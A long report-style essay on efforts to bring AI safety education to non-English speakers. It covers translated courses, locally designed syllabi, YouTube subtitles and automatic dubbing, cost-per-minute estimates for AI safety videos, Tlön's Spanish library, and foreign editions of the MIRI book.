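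Marques finished in early June 2024, and 80.000 Horas published the course for free, but there was almost nobody to use it. The online programme had not started, the Ribeirão Preto group seemed inactive, and the Rio group did not know how it would continue the next semester. However, a dormant group at the university's main campus in São Paulo was restarting and had expressed interest. Marques also hoped new groups would form after a conference at the end of June, which drew about 200 people and had AI safety among its main subjects.

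Araujo approved the grant partly because the translation had a clear audience in the newly founded study groups at top Brazilian universities. But student groups usually depend on a few organisers, who may have graduated or become busy by the time a translator has found funding and spent several months on the work. It might be safer to translate each week's readings just ahead of a group that is already meeting. Members would get the early readings sooner and could point out whatever they did not understand, though the translator would have to keep up with their timetable.

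Brazil did get more groups soon afterwards. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which publishes the *AI Safety Atlas*, had created a ten-day training camp, ML4Good, and a Brazilian edition took place in July 2024. CeSIA credits that edition with creating or reviving groups in Argentina, Colombia and Brazil, including one at the University of São Paulo. Alignment Ecosystem Development's directory, *In-person AI safety communities*, describes AI Safety Brazil as very active, with monthly meetups and study groups. The Brazilian groups are an obvious audience for the Portuguese course, but it is unknown whether any of them has used it, because Marques's progress reports stop in mid-2024.

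BlueDot Impact has since changed its courses, as both Marques and Araujo had feared. It now recommends that newcomers start with AGI Strategy, a 25-hour course on the incentives and risks of AI development. Technical AI Safety comes later and requires a basic understanding of how language models learn. A Brazilian who finishes the introductory course that Marques translated and wants to continue with BlueDot will therefore probably have to start again in English with AGI Strategy.

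The translation still has some use. BlueDot Impact's *Alignment Course* set out to introduce the key concepts of AI safety, and readings on such concepts go out of date slowly. A small team could keep them and replace the readings on current models and techniques, but it would need new permissions and someone to check what is out of date, and the original project didn't budget for this.

### English readings with local discussion

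The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) runs its *AI Safety Fundamentals* course without translating the material. Participants work through BlueDot's AI Alignment course on their own and then meet for two and a half hours on Friday afternoons. Nine sessions cover concepts, and in the four that follow, each participant carries out a small project with a mentor. To get a certificate, participants have to attend at least seven of the nine concept sessions and complete the project.

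The hub can start teaching as soon as it has a room and a facilitator, without asking dozens of authors for permission. Participants also learn the English vocabulary they will need if they go into research, which the hub wants to help students do, but applicants must have good English. BAISH still lists the course, which uses the old alignment curriculum, as active in 2026.

Another Buenos Aires programme, Boske's *Safe AI Buenos Aires Course*, ran from the end of March to June 2025, online and in person. Participants chose between a governance track from BlueDot and an alignment track from the *AI Safety Atlas*. Boske advertised the languages as "English + additional language support", which could mean a Spanish-speaking facilitator, translated notes or something else. There seem to be no public figures on how many people took or finished either Buenos Aires course.

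In February and March 2026, AI Safety Collab offered an online group that promised to cover the fundamentals entirely in Spanish. Angel Tenorio in Mexico and Osmani in Spain, who also writes the weekly Spanish newsletter, facilitated it. Spanish speakers could join from any country and at any level. Meeting online suits a language with many speakers but few people interested in AI safety in any one city.

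ENAIS provided much of what the Brazilians had lacked. According to ENAIS, its staff handle applications, scheduling and the online infrastructure, and train the facilitators. Local organisers mainly publicise the course and find people to lead the groups, which takes two to ten hours a week before the course starts and no more than three afterwards. But ENAIS had no money to pay facilitators that winter, so the programme depended on volunteers.

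The Spanish group probably used English readings. Its advertised topics were capabilities, risks, strategies and governance, which match the first four chapters of the *AI Safety Atlas* in order, and the wider programme used that book. No enrolment or completion figures for the group seem to be public. The 54% completion rate covers AI Safety Collab as a whole, so it doesn't show whether people were more likely to finish when they could talk in Spanish.

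Participants can now translate the readings for themselves, which weakens the case for preparing a whole curriculum in advance. The Rio group was already doing this before Marques finished. Organisers of general AI courses have also automated translation on a larger scale. In *Translating AI and ML for Beginners Curriculums in less than a day*, bethanyjep (2025), who was working at Microsoft, described using a translation program on two complete beginners' courses. A fast translation isn't necessarily a good one, but a good draft of Marques's 177,000 words would no longer take months.

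People who have used different programs may use different words for the same idea, but a facilitator can resolve most of these differences by handing out a one-page glossary before the first meeting. The group could still switch to a newer reading at any time.

### Courses designed locally

A course can be designed locally and still depend heavily on English. Abriola's *Fundamentos modernos de Artificial General Intelligence Safety* sets out a mostly theoretical course for the computing department of the University of Buenos Aires. It begins with machine learning and language models, then turns to how an AI system could end up with goals its makers did not intend. Later topics include the problem of switching such a system off and methods for containing it, supervising it, and examining its internal workings. The last part covers regulation and uses game theory to analyse races in which each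 competitor cuts corners because the others do.

The syllabus is in Spanish, but all ten works in its bibliography are in English. They range from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers, to technical papers on how training can go wrong. Students need to read English, but they have a lecturer to explain the difficult parts in Spanish. This suits someone who can read a paper slowly in English but would miss much of a fast discussion.

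Abriola's choice of terms shows how unsettled the Spanish vocabulary is. "Alignment" is "alineación" in the course description and "alineamiento" in the list of topics. Half the course's title stays in English, as does "specification gaming", in which a system meets the letter of its instructions but not their purpose.

In France, CeSIA teaches accredited courses at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris and at ENS Paris-Saclay, where the course is part of a master's programme in AI. The course consists of seven two-hour sessions and a project. CeSIA's *Impact* reports about 100 ENS students a year.

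Accreditation solves several problems of volunteer courses. The university supplies the room and the students, and students who pass earn credit towards a degree, which is worth more than a volunteer group's certificate. The course also continues when a student organiser leaves. But an organisation has to persuade a university to accept the subject and find someone qualified to teach it. The course also reaches only that university's students.

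CeSIA put its French lectures on YouTube and adapted the course into a textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*, which it wrote in English. English was a sensible choice for a textbook intended for international use, since groups in Canada, India and Hungary have used it. However, French students outside the two universities may not have the more detailed text in their own language, only the lectures.

People who design their own course can choose arguments that suit their audience. In presentations on AI risk, CeSIA generally prefers failures that researchers have demonstrated and avoids theoretical ideas such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Abriola teaches the thesis. Either choice can be right for a particular group of students, but translators who have promised not to change the content cannot choose which arguments to include.

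For its *First Introduction Session*, AI Safety Türkiye reworked BlueDot's governance course into a five-week programme that it wanted to be more focused and up to date than the original. The group received nearly twice as many applications as it had places, and some participants later got into BlueDot's own courses. According to AI Safety Türkiye's *Events*, the group ran the programme again with another guest researcher. The organisers do not state which language they used, but some of the discussion was probably in English because the guests, Sarah Weiler and Jelle Donders, came from abroad.

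Some Turkish participants went on to BlueDot's course, which suggests that a local course can prepare people for an English one. This is encouraging for anyone recruiting researchers, but the group does not say how many went on, and those who could follow BlueDot's course may have been able to apply to it directly.

Sometimes a translation would not help much because the original is too advanced. Data engineering students in Mérida, Mexico, felt overwhelmed when they tried ARENA 3.0, a technical AI safety course, and asked where students could start and what they should already know. A Spanish translation of ARENA would not have answered either question. The students wrote their own guide in Spanish, *AI safety guide for true beginners by true begginers*, which starts with more basic material, such as how a language model turns words into mathematics.

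### What local organisers can borrow

Most groups can adapt an existing course rather than write one from scratch. BlueDot Impact lets anyone share and adapt its resource lists, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents without asking first. Groups have to credit BlueDot, accept the material without any guarantee and make clear who is running the course.

This last condition limits how organisers can advertise. They may say they are following a curriculum developed by BlueDot, but not that they are running "the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course" in their town, and they may claim to be collaborating with BlueDot only if it has agreed. Similarly, a student society may certify that someone completed its own course "based on the BlueDot Impact curriculum", but not that they completed BlueDot's course. This could be a disadvantage where employers have heard of BlueDot but not of the local group.

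The permission does not cover most of the readings, because BlueDot only links to them. Anyone who wants to copy or translate them may have to ask each owner, as Marques did. Groups that discuss the English pages in Spanish or write their own summaries avoid this problem.

BlueDot Impact also publishes its facilitator training materials and most of its course software, but will not train other groups' facilitators or host the software for them. Groups with especially talented participants and a good case for the course's impact can apply for money towards a venue, snacks or a stipend. The rules make no special provision for translation.

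The EA Forum version of these rules also allows an official local cohort. BlueDot Impact would pay the facilitator its normal rate, and participants would get its certificate, career support and access to its online community. The facilitator must have taught for BlueDot before or know the field very well, and every participant must pass BlueDot's usual selection. The cohort cannot go ahead if too few people from the area pass, which would be a serious obstacle in a language with few applicants. Good candidates might also do badly if they had to apply in English. The version on BlueDot's own blog does not mention official cohorts, so a group should ask BlueDot before counting on one.

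The *AI Safety Atlas* should be easier to translate than a BlueDot course because one team wrote it as a single book. A translator can deal with one publisher and does not have to reconcile the vocabulary of dozens of authors. The first four of its nine chapters cover capabilities, risks, strategies and governance. The other five are more technical and cover testing AI systems, specifying goals, how systems generalise from training, supervising systems that surpass people, and understanding how systems work inside.

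CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* offers local organisers free facilitation guides and help designing a curriculum. Unlike BlueDot, CeSIA is willing to put its name on a local group's certificates. Requirements vary, but participants usually have to attend at least 80% of the sessions, read the textbook, join in the discussions and submit a final project or equivalent.

The *AI Safety Atlas* seems to exist only in English. Its entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, last modified in July 2026, lists no other language, although volunteers may have unpublished drafts. A group that wants its own version need not translate all 600 pages. The first four chapters would make a good first project for a small team, provided someone agreed to keep the translation up to date. They are the least technical, and they were enough for the five-week programme that ENAIS ran in early 2026.

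### Courses in other languages

There seems to be no Chinese translation of a complete cohort course, but some shorter texts have been translated for a lecture series. In the EA Forum discussion *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions*, a staff member of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety with a focus on China, said that Concordia had organised what it called the first lecture series on AI alignment in China, with well-known researchers from abroad such as Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah. Concordia translated a number of texts into Chinese to publicise the lectures, so the translations had an audience and a date from the start.

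Chinese universities also have their own material. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is a Chinese-language survey from Peking University, meant to be suitable for beginners, that refers readers to a longer paper for more detail. Ji, Qiu and colleagues also run a website with tutorials and collections of papers. The same university has a course by Zhu called *Large Language Models and Alignment*. In Hong Kong, HKU's *CCAI9003 Artificial Intelligence*, which has an English course description, introduces students from any discipline to AI safety, including the possibility of catastrophe. Given these courses, Chinese students may need a translated BlueDot curriculum less than students in countries where no university teaches the subject.

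Elsewhere, local groups mostly organise the teaching and take the textbook from abroad. Paperclip Minimizers, a Russian-speaking group on CeSIA's list, completed an eight-week course with the *AI Safety Atlas* as part of AI Safety Collab. AI Safety UAE's *Literacy Working Group* advertised in English an eight-week course in Dubai for up to ten people, using the same book. AI Safety India invited a "global cohort", also in English, to its course *Fundamentals of Safe AI*. English makes sense for both courses, since Dubai's residents come from many countries and educated Indians often share no other language, but neither will reach people who read only Arabic or Hindi.

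AI Safety Indonesia's *Batch 01* advertised a course for an Indonesian audience on key terms, risks and ways to reduce them, taught by AI safety scholars from Stanford. In Japan, a private science and engineering university has run a seven-week graduate course open to exchange students. Alignment Ecosystem Development also lists a Tokyo group that meets monthly to study the AI safety literature. The group keeps up with new research, so a translated introduction would help the people it hopes to recruit more than its current members.

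## Videos: subtitles, dubs and commissioned local productions

Videos are a good way to reach the general public because each one takes only ten or twenty minutes to watch, while a course takes several hours a week. The general public is also the audience least likely to follow material in English. A translator can add subtitles or a dub (a replacement voice track, recorded by people or generated by software) to an existing video, or a local creator can make a new one.

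### Subtitles

Subtitles suit a group with no recording equipment. Someone translates the English line by line and keeps each line short enough to read before it disappears. Volunteers for Game Maker's Toolkit, a YouTube channel about video game design, do this on the subtitling site Amara, which adds the finished subtitles to the video on YouTube.

A large project can attract many volunteer subtitlers. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Subtitle heroes speak complexity in many languages*, 467 people have subtitled videos for the institute's online science courses, and anyone who completes 120 minutes gets a T-shirt. One of the most active, Diego Diaz Cordova in Buenos Aires, saw translating into Spanish partly as a way to retake the course. AI safety groups could invite students who have just finished an English-language course and want to review it to subtitle its videos.

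Viewers can also get subtitles without a translator. Caltech has a series of short videos explaining AI, including rogue AI and regulation, and tells foreign viewers to turn on YouTube's automatic caption translation. This takes no effort, but it only works if the English captions are good, and most of those in Marques's course were not.

Even good subtitles make viewers read while they watch, which is hardest when the video also shows a graph or a quotation in English. When the presenter speaks faster than viewers can read, the translator has to shorten the text. Subtitles can also spoil jokes, because viewers often read the punchline before the presenter says it. They don't help people who listen to videos while cooking or driving.

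Subtitles don't help anyone find a video. Someone who searches YouTube in Portuguese is unlikely to come across a video whose title and description are only in English. Translating these takes a few minutes, and YouTube's search then uses the translated versions.

### Several voice tracks on one video

Creators who wanted to dub their videos used to need a separate YouTube channel for each language. MrBeast ran several. He replaced them with a single channel after testing dubs in 11 languages on 11 of his top videos, according to Fortune's *YouTube stars like MrBeast and Adam Waheed are using A.I* (2023).

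According to YouTube's *Add Multi-language features to your videos*, a channel's owner can upload an extra audio file for each language to the same video. YouTube plays the track in the viewer's preferred language, which it infers from their watch history, and the viewer can change the language in the player. The owner can also add translated titles, descriptions and thumbnails, and see how many views each audio language gets.

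The channel's owner is still responsible for making the dubbed tracks. This means translating the script so that it sounds natural aloud, recording it, and mixing the new voice with the original music and sound effects. The finished file must be roughly as long as the video, but the same sentence often takes longer to say in Spanish or German, so the translator has to shorten it or the speaker has to hurry. Only the owner can upload the file, so volunteers who want to dub one of Rob Miles's videos need his cooperation as well as his permission.

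A new voice track doesn't change the picture, so labels, charts and extracts from papers stay in English, and jokes about on-screen text no longer work. Fixing this means editing the images and publishing a separate video, which loses the advantage of keeping every language on one video. Animated channels such as Rational Animations at least avoid showing a presenter whose lips don't match the words.

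YouTube advises channel owners to concentrate on one or two languages and, if they can afford it, to dub at least half of their old videos. A small AI safety group would therefore do better to dub ten videos into Spanish than one video into ten languages, because someone who enjoys the first video then has another to watch.

YouTube's promotional article *Unlock a world of viewers with multi-language audio* reports that, as of July 2025, creators who uploaded extra audio tracks got on average over 25% of their watch time from views in languages other than the video's main one. The chef Jamie Oliver's channel tripled its views. At 25%, a channel with 75,000 hours of viewing in English would have another 25,000 in other languages, an increase of a third. The real gain is smaller if some of those viewers would otherwise have watched in English.

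An AI safety channel may not see the same result, for several reasons. The average covers only creators who chose to upload tracks, and YouTube recommends the feature to channels that already have viewers in several countries or frequent comments in other languages. The average also depends on which creators are counted, since YouTube reported a little over 15% for the first testers. And the best-known examples are cooks and entertainers, whose videos people can enjoy while missing half the words, whereas viewers need to follow an argument about why an AI system might deceive its makers to get anything from it. A bad dub is therefore more harmful for AI safety than for cookery, though a good one could also be more valuable.

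### Automatic dubs

An automatic dub needs no translator or voice actor. *Explaining auto dubbing* (Rijo, 2026) describes how software transcribes the speech, translates the transcript, generates a voice in the new language and adds the result to the original video as another soundtrack. Errors carry over from each stage to the next, so if the software mishears a technical term, the translation will be wrong too.

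YouTube first offered automatic dubs of English videos in eight languages. By early 2026 it had opened the feature to everyone and expanded it to 27 languages, according to its announcement, *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing*. In December 2025, more than 6 million people a day watched at least ten minutes of automatically dubbed video.

YouTube's *Use automatic dubbing* lists 20 languages into which the software can dub an English video. It can translate many of the 27 languages, including Chinese, Turkish, Vietnamese and Swahili, only into English. Hausa, the language of Usman's flyer, is not listed at all. Automatic dubbing is therefore most useful for languages that already have plenty of translators, such as French and Spanish, although it also covers Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Punjabi.

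YouTube's AI dubbing is on by default for eligible channels, so an AI safety channel's videos may be dubbed into Polish without its owner choosing this. YouTube labels these tracks in the video's description, but *Here's Why You Might Be Hearing AI Voice-Overs On YouTube* (Corbett, 2026) describes people hearing them without realising it. If the dub garbles an explanation, those viewers may blame the presenter.

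YouTube warns that its dubbing software has trouble with names, idioms and jargon, which make up a good part of most AI safety videos. The software also rejects videos in which people talk too fast and videos longer than two hours, which rules out many podcast interviews. Owners can ask to approve dubs before publication, which lets a speaker of the language read the transcript and listen to the track, but nobody can correct the dub. If a Polish reviewer finds that "alignment" has been translated as "levelling", the owner can publish the mistake, withhold the whole track or replace it with a human recording. YouTube (2026) said in May that it was building tools for adjusting dubs.

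Until owners have those tools, they can do more by changing the original video. YouTube suggests speaking clearly and not letting people talk over each other. A presenter could also explain each technical term in plain words when it first comes up, which would give the software an easier sentence to translate and help English-speaking beginners.

Tone is harder to fix. In some languages the software now imitates the speaker's pitch and intonation, and YouTube is testing a feature that adjusts the speaker's lips, but The Decoder's *YouTube rolls out multilingual audio tracks to millions of creators* judged YouTube's voices worse than those of specialist companies. Some AI safety videos rely heavily on their presenter. 80,000 Hours thinks its channel AI in Context succeeded partly because its host, Aric Floyd, is charming and earnest on camera, and one viewer wrote that his "gentle, well informed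 voice" had broken their heart. Dubbing him with a synthetic voice would remove the voice that viewer liked.

### What the main channels offer

It is unclear how far the best-known AI safety channels have gone beyond the automatic dubs. There are public estimates of costs and views for Rob Miles, Rational Animations, AI in Context and Drew Spartz's channel Species, but none of the four seems to have published view counts by language or a list of its human dubs and translated subtitles. Recent videos on all four probably have automatic dubs, unless the owners switched the feature off.

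The gap is most noticeable for AI in Context, because 80,000 Hours has published so much else about the channel. By December 2025, its film about *AI 2027* had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of viewing, and its second long video, on the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", had 2.7 million views and 419,000 hours. The review covers lighting, props, thumbnails and the presenter, but not language. YouTube's analytics would show the language breakdown, so any of these channels could check it quickly.

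Soon after the first film came out, a commenter from the group aisafety.berlin suggested sister channels in other languages in the discussion under *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*. The commenter cited Kurzgesagt, a popular science channel with 24 million subscribers in English and about 2 million each in German and Spanish. The group offered to help with German but thought Spanish, Hindi and perhaps Mandarin were more important.

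A separate channel is more work than an extra track because it starts with no subscribers and someone has to run it. But the local team can translate on-screen text, answer comments and choose its own titles. Choosing titles locally may matter a good deal. 80,000 Hours said it was crucial to keep testing titles and thumbnails on the *AI 2027* film after its release, and the title that did best in English won't necessarily attract Hindi-speaking viewers.

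Kurzgesagt's numbers suggest that a translated channel reaches a small fraction of the original's audience, but this isn't always the case. In *The Power of Translated Content*, a nonprofit reports that its 40 animated biographies had 42 million views in English and 84 million in ten other languages combined. Donors had commissioned some of the translations for regions they cared about. The biographies were not about AI, and total views don't show how heavily each version was promoted.

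### Advising French YouTubers

CeSIA, the French group behind the *AI Safety Atlas*, instead helped people who already had an audience. Around the end of 2024, CeSIA reported that it had advised, worked with or given interviews to nine French YouTubers. One of the resulting videos passed three million views in a month.

That video was by a YouTuber called Ego. CeSIA says in a later funding proposal, *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*, that it spent about 20 hours checking facts, improving arguments and suggesting angles, and that the video later passed four million views. CeSIA also persuaded Ego to change a message that it thought would leave viewers feeling hopeless. The French television channel TF1 then asked CeSIA for an internal presentation.

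A video made by a French YouTuber avoids most of the problems with dubbing. The pictures, jokes and title are in French from the start, viewers already trust the voice, and the creator can choose what to explain and how. CeSIA needed only staff who knew the subject and could interest a YouTuber in it.

CeSIA budgeted $36,000 for about 900 hours of work, or $40 an hour. At that rate, its advice to Ego cost $800, and the video got four million views, or 5,000 per dollar. The cost per view is this low mainly because it leaves out Ego's costs. Ego wrote, filmed and edited the video, and might have made one about AI anyway. CeSIA can fairly claim to have made the video more accurate, and perhaps more hopeful, but it can't take credit for the video's audience.

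Ego was also exceptional. The only other video for which CeSIA gives figures, by a YouTuber called IA Mania, took about 10 hours of advice and got 25,000 views, or about 60 per dollar. CeSIA allowed for luck in its forecast for six more months of work, giving a 50% chance of more than 2 million views in total and a 10% chance of more than 10 million. It put the expected cost at about one cent per view, but at the median forecast of 2 million views, the cost is nearly two cents.

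The video appears to have reached people who would not normally hear about AI safety. Clément Dumas, a commenter on the proposal, wrote that family members had started asking him about AI safety, and that many students at a talk he gave had seen the video and already knew the basics of alignment. CeSIA estimated that the video had reached almost 10% of French YouTube users, though this assumes that every view came from a different person in France.

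The disadvantage is that the adviser doesn't control the result. IA Mania's earlier videos had been more enthusiastic about speeding up AI, and CeSIA found working with him harder, though it was quite satisfied with the video. CeSIA expected about one video in six to fall below its standards. Moss pointed out in reply to Todd that a translator who starts from a good original takes less risk.

CeSIA hoped to extend the work to English-speaking creators and possibly to other European languages. The funding site Manifund lists the proposal as "Not funded", with nothing raised, although one commenter offered to pay for it if CeSIA reopened the application. CeSIA had postponed sponsoring creators directly because it expected this to cost from €50,000 to more than €1 million.

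### Putting a value on a minute of viewing

A funder who has to choose between a dub, an adviser and another English video needs some way to compare them. The best-known attempt comes from Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025). They count the minutes that people spend watching, adjust them for quality, and divide by the cost:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message) ÷ cost

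The share watched is the average proportion of the video that people sit through, which Abramovitch took to be 33% where he had no data from the creator. The other three factors are matters of judgment:

- **Audience** is 1 for a random member of the human population. It rises for people with more influence or resources, or at a turning point in their careers, and usually lies between 0.1 and 100.
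- **Fidelity** measures how well the video gets an important message across. The average Rob Miles video scores 1, so a video scores 0.5 if two minutes of it are worth one minute of Miles.
- **Message** runs from 1, for exactly what the funder wants people to hear, to −1 for the opposite.

Abramovitch found that good AI safety channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. He estimated that paying to promote a video on YouTube buys about 8 minutes per dollar, before any adjustment.

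The formula can be applied to a dub, though Chen and Abramovitch did not do so. In an invented example, a group spends $600 on dubbing a 15-minute video into Spanish. The Spanish track gets 24,000 views, and people watch a third of the video on average. That makes 120,000 minutes, or 200 per dollar. If the dub is slightly less clear than a Miles video, with a fidelity of 0.8, and the message is exactly right, the figure falls to 160. Everything then depends on the audience:

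| Who the funder thinks is watching | Audience factor | Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with little influence on AI | 0.25 | 40 |
| A random sample of humanity | 1 | 160 |
| Many students, engineers and officials | 4 | 640 |

The same dub, with the same viewing figures, is poor value for money in the first row and better value than most of the English channels in the last. Someone who mainly wants to recruit researchers may choose a low factor, reasoning that future researchers will watch in English anyway, while someone who wants voters and officials in Madrid to understand the issue may choose a high one.

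The comparison with English channels also makes the dub look better than it should, because the $600 doesn't include the cost of making the original. The problem is worse for an automatic dub, which costs the channel nothing, so any viewing gives it an infinite score unless the funder counts the time spent reviewing it.

Abramovitch's audience factors show how this can work against other languages. He gave Miles's viewers a 12 and Rational Animations' viewers a 4, largely because almost everyone he asked named Miles first and a few said Miles's videos had helped lead them to careers in AI safety. A creator in the ranking objected that Miles was simply the earliest. The people Abramovitch asked probably worked in English, so they were unlikely to mention a Portuguese video, even one that had influenced many Brazilians.

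The same creator found mistakes in the data. After correcting the viewing time and cost of their own short clips, they calculated 389 minutes per dollar, compared with Abramovitch's 18. Estimates for dubs could easily be as far off, since channels don't publish their figures by language.

The creator made a more basic criticism in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, arguing that minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. The main example, a Siliconversations video urging viewers to email their political representatives, had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. A Rational Animations video made with the campaign group ControlAI had 1.4 million views but, the creator believed, led to far fewer emails. The creator proposed counting views instead of minutes and multiplying them by the proportion that lead to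 action.

Michael Dickens, another critic, suspected that the hundredth minute someone watches matters much less than the first. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a one-minute clip, and that longer videos and books are more likely to change what they do. If Dickens is right, the formula undervalues a video in a language that has almost none, because most of its viewers won't have watched one before.

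Counting the actions viewers take has its own difficulties for a translated video. A dub can repeat the request to write to a representative, but the link has to lead to a tool that covers the viewer's country and works in their language. The *AI 2027* film sends viewers to the websites of 80,000 Hours, BlueDot and ControlAI. Someone who watched it in Hindi because they don't know English may be as moved as an American viewer but unable to use those sites.

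Minutes watched and emails don't measure whether anyone has understood the argument. The creator who criticised the formula needed an interview, the full text and two videos, all in English, to understand *AI 2027* properly. 80,000 Hours says it has no good data on who watches its videos or whether they change anyone's behaviour. It guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website.

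## Websites, reading lists and books

Text is simpler to translate than video because nobody has to record a voice or edit the visuals, but there is usually far more of it. A thorough website on AI safety has hundreds of linked pages, and its owners keep revising them, so some translated pages may be out of date before the translator has finished the rest.

### Tlön's libraries

The largest translated library that covers AI safety appears to be Altruismo Eficaz, a Spanish site from the translation organisation Tlön. Its director, Pablo Stafforini, announced the site in March 2025. With funding from Open Philanthropy, Tlön had by then translated over 650,000 words, more than three times the length of the alignment curriculum that Marques translated into Portuguese.

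The library holds the effective altruism handbook, dozens of other well-known posts, short biographies of the authors and hundreds of mostly brief entries from the EA Forum's wiki. AI safety is one of several subjects. The audio edition, Altruismo Eficaz, includes an article on technical research that could stop AI systems from behaving dangerously and a survey of work on AI governance, as well as episodes on forecasting and factory farming. Tlön doesn't seem to have published a figure for how much of the library is about AI.

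Every article has one or more tags, and each tag is also a short encyclopedia entry. The EA Forum and LessWrong work the same way in English, where readers can look up an unfamiliar term almost anywhere. The entries matter more in a translated library because they may be the only introduction to some of these ideas in Spanish.

The references took more work. Tlön replaced each reference in the English text with a unique key, which the site uses to generate the full citation. The site can also use the key to show a paper's abstract in Spanish or read out a shorter citation in the audio version. When someone translates a work, every article that cites it can automatically point to the Spanish version. In an ordinary translated essay, the references keep leading to English pages until an editor changes them by hand.

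Tlön also narrates every page. It started with human narrators, and Martin Wullich, a well-known Argentine voice actor, reads some of the articles. It then compared synthetic voices from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs sounded best but cost about ten times as much as Microsoft's service, the next best. Tlön chose ElevenLabs anyway, partly because Microsoft's voice mispronounced certain Spanish words. It stopped hiring human narrators because they cost more and were harder to organise.

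Tlön's software has to adapt lists, footnotes and pictures so that a synthetic voice can read the page aloud. It uses AI to describe images and turn formulas into words. It reads out notes that add to the argument and skips those that only give a source. The narrations are also available on Spotify and Apple Podcasts.

At the launch, Tlön planned to add two to four articles a month, aiming to publish each within a week of the English original. That is at most 48 articles a year, a small fraction of what appears on the EA Forum and LessWrong. Readers of Altruismo Eficaz can therefore follow some important new arguments almost as soon as English readers can, but they depend on Tlön to choose which ones.

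Tlön then adapted its software to work in any language. In March 2025 it named Arabic, French, Italian, Japanese and Korean as its next languages. It now lists libraries in Italian, Japanese, Korean and Turkish as well as Spanish, and is preparing others in Arabic, Chinese, French and Serbian.

Some of the texts for the remaining sites already exist. French and Arabic groups had entered many translations of the same introductory essays on a spreadsheet that Rose (2022) set up to help translators coordinate. The sheet had columns for 15 languages and a section of 11 works on AI, including the alignment curriculum and three Wikipedia articles. Some finished translations had not reached readers. Portuguese versions of two long essays, on how soon and how suddenly powerful AI might arrive, were marked as unpublished, and other entries led only to a shared document. Rose warned that the sheet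 was very incomplete and that many translations had not been checked for quality.

Tlön now keeps a multilingual database of existing translations, which could save others the searching that took Ramiro so long in Brazil.

Spanish speakers can also read material with no English original. The RiesgosIA.org project, which Nicolás Rodríguez and a colleague are building, sorts AI risks into 118 entries laid out like the periodic table. *Introducing RiesgosIA.org* lists jailbreaks (ways of getting an AI system to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (tampering with what it learns from) among them. The editors can revise an entry without comparing it with an English page, but they have to do the research themselves. A catalogue of risks also doesn't replace the long arguments that Tlön translates.

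### Question-and-answer sites

A translator can finish one essay, publish it and stop, but this doesn't work well for AISafety.info, because readers are supposed to move from one answer to the next as new objections occur to them. The site had 280 answers online at its soft launch and hundreds more in draft. If volunteers translated 20 answers into Polish, a reader would run out after a few clicks and land on an English page.

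The answers also keep changing. Paid editors spent two three-month periods improving and expanding them before the soft launch, and the team then asked experts and volunteers for more corrections. Suppose that editors revise 5% of the 280 answers each month. A translator would then have to compare 14 answers with their old versions and correct the translations, which comes to 70 corrections across five languages. Many of the changes would be small, but translators would have to check them all to find out which.

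*Keep Stampy Alive*, a fundraising appeal from the team behind Stampy's AI Safety Info (AISafety.info), lists translating the best AI safety articles among the things the team would do with more money. This might mean other people's essays rather than the site's own answers. The team was down to a skeleton crew and had committed only to finishing a better chatbot and a video with Miles. The site seems to be available only in English.

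The chatbot may be cheaper. A language model could look up the relevant English answers and reply in Polish, using the latest version of each answer without anyone having to retranslate it. But no reviewer could check the replies beforehand, and search engines would have no Polish page to show people who had never heard of the site. A team with little money could translate the 20 or 30 most-read answers as ordinary pages and leave the rest to the chatbot.

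### A book with several publishers

Volunteers avoid translating most books because a publisher has to be involved. But when a book sells well, foreign publishers buy the rights, hire a translator and put the book into shops.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in English in September 2025. By June 2026 it was available in seven other languages, according to *Announcing* (2026), a newsletter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both authors work. MIRI wants the book to reach a global audience because it is campaigning for an international halt to developing the most advanced AI, which would need political support in many countries. In March 2026 it asked for introductions to content creators and others who could promote the book abroad.

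The publishers' contracts cover the book but not its online supplement. For each chapter, MIRI wrote a page that answers common questions and gives details the book leaves out. It expected these pages to total 150,000 to 300,000 words. Before the book appeared, MIRI advertised for professional translators and fluent second readers in eight languages. Tlön is preparing translations of what it calls the book's appendices in three of those languages.

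| Language | Printed book | MIRI sought translators for the supplement | Tlön is preparing a translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4 March 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Italian | By March 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Bulgarian | By March 2026 | Yes | No |
| Dutch | 24 March 2026 | Yes | No |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 2 April 2026 | No | No |
| Japanese | 22 April 2026 | No | No |
| Korean | By June 2026 | Yes | No |
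| German | Around September 2026 | No | No |
| Mandarin | Expected in late 2026 | Yes | No |
| Russian | Not on MIRI's June 2026 list | Yes | Yes |
| Vietnamese | Not on MIRI's June 2026 list | Yes | No |

MIRI had a practical reason to want the supplement in each language. Printed QR codes in the English book link to the website, but foreign publishers would not print codes that led to an English site. Without a Dutch page, for example, Dutch readers would get no link.

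When MIRI asked for help, someone questioned whether translating into Dutch was worthwhile, since nearly all educated Dutch people read English well. Another person replied that they can, but that reading a whole book in English is a chore for people who don't often read the language. This is a better argument for translating books than for translating short articles. MIRI still thought that Dutch and Bulgarian would be among the first languages it dropped if it had to cut some.

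MIRI allowed professionals to use language models to speed up their work but turned down volunteers who offered only machine translation. It did not want to send thousands of readers to hundreds of pages of "content we can't even verify that we endorse". A mistake on the book's own website would hurt MIRI more than a mistake on a volunteer's blog would hurt the volunteer, because readers would take it for the authors' view.

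On the Russian site, MIRI's press page for the book (*Пресс-кит*) is only partly translated. The authors' biographies and the licence for the pictures are in Russian, but all the endorsements, including those from the actor Stephen Fry and the economist Ben Bernanke, are still in English.

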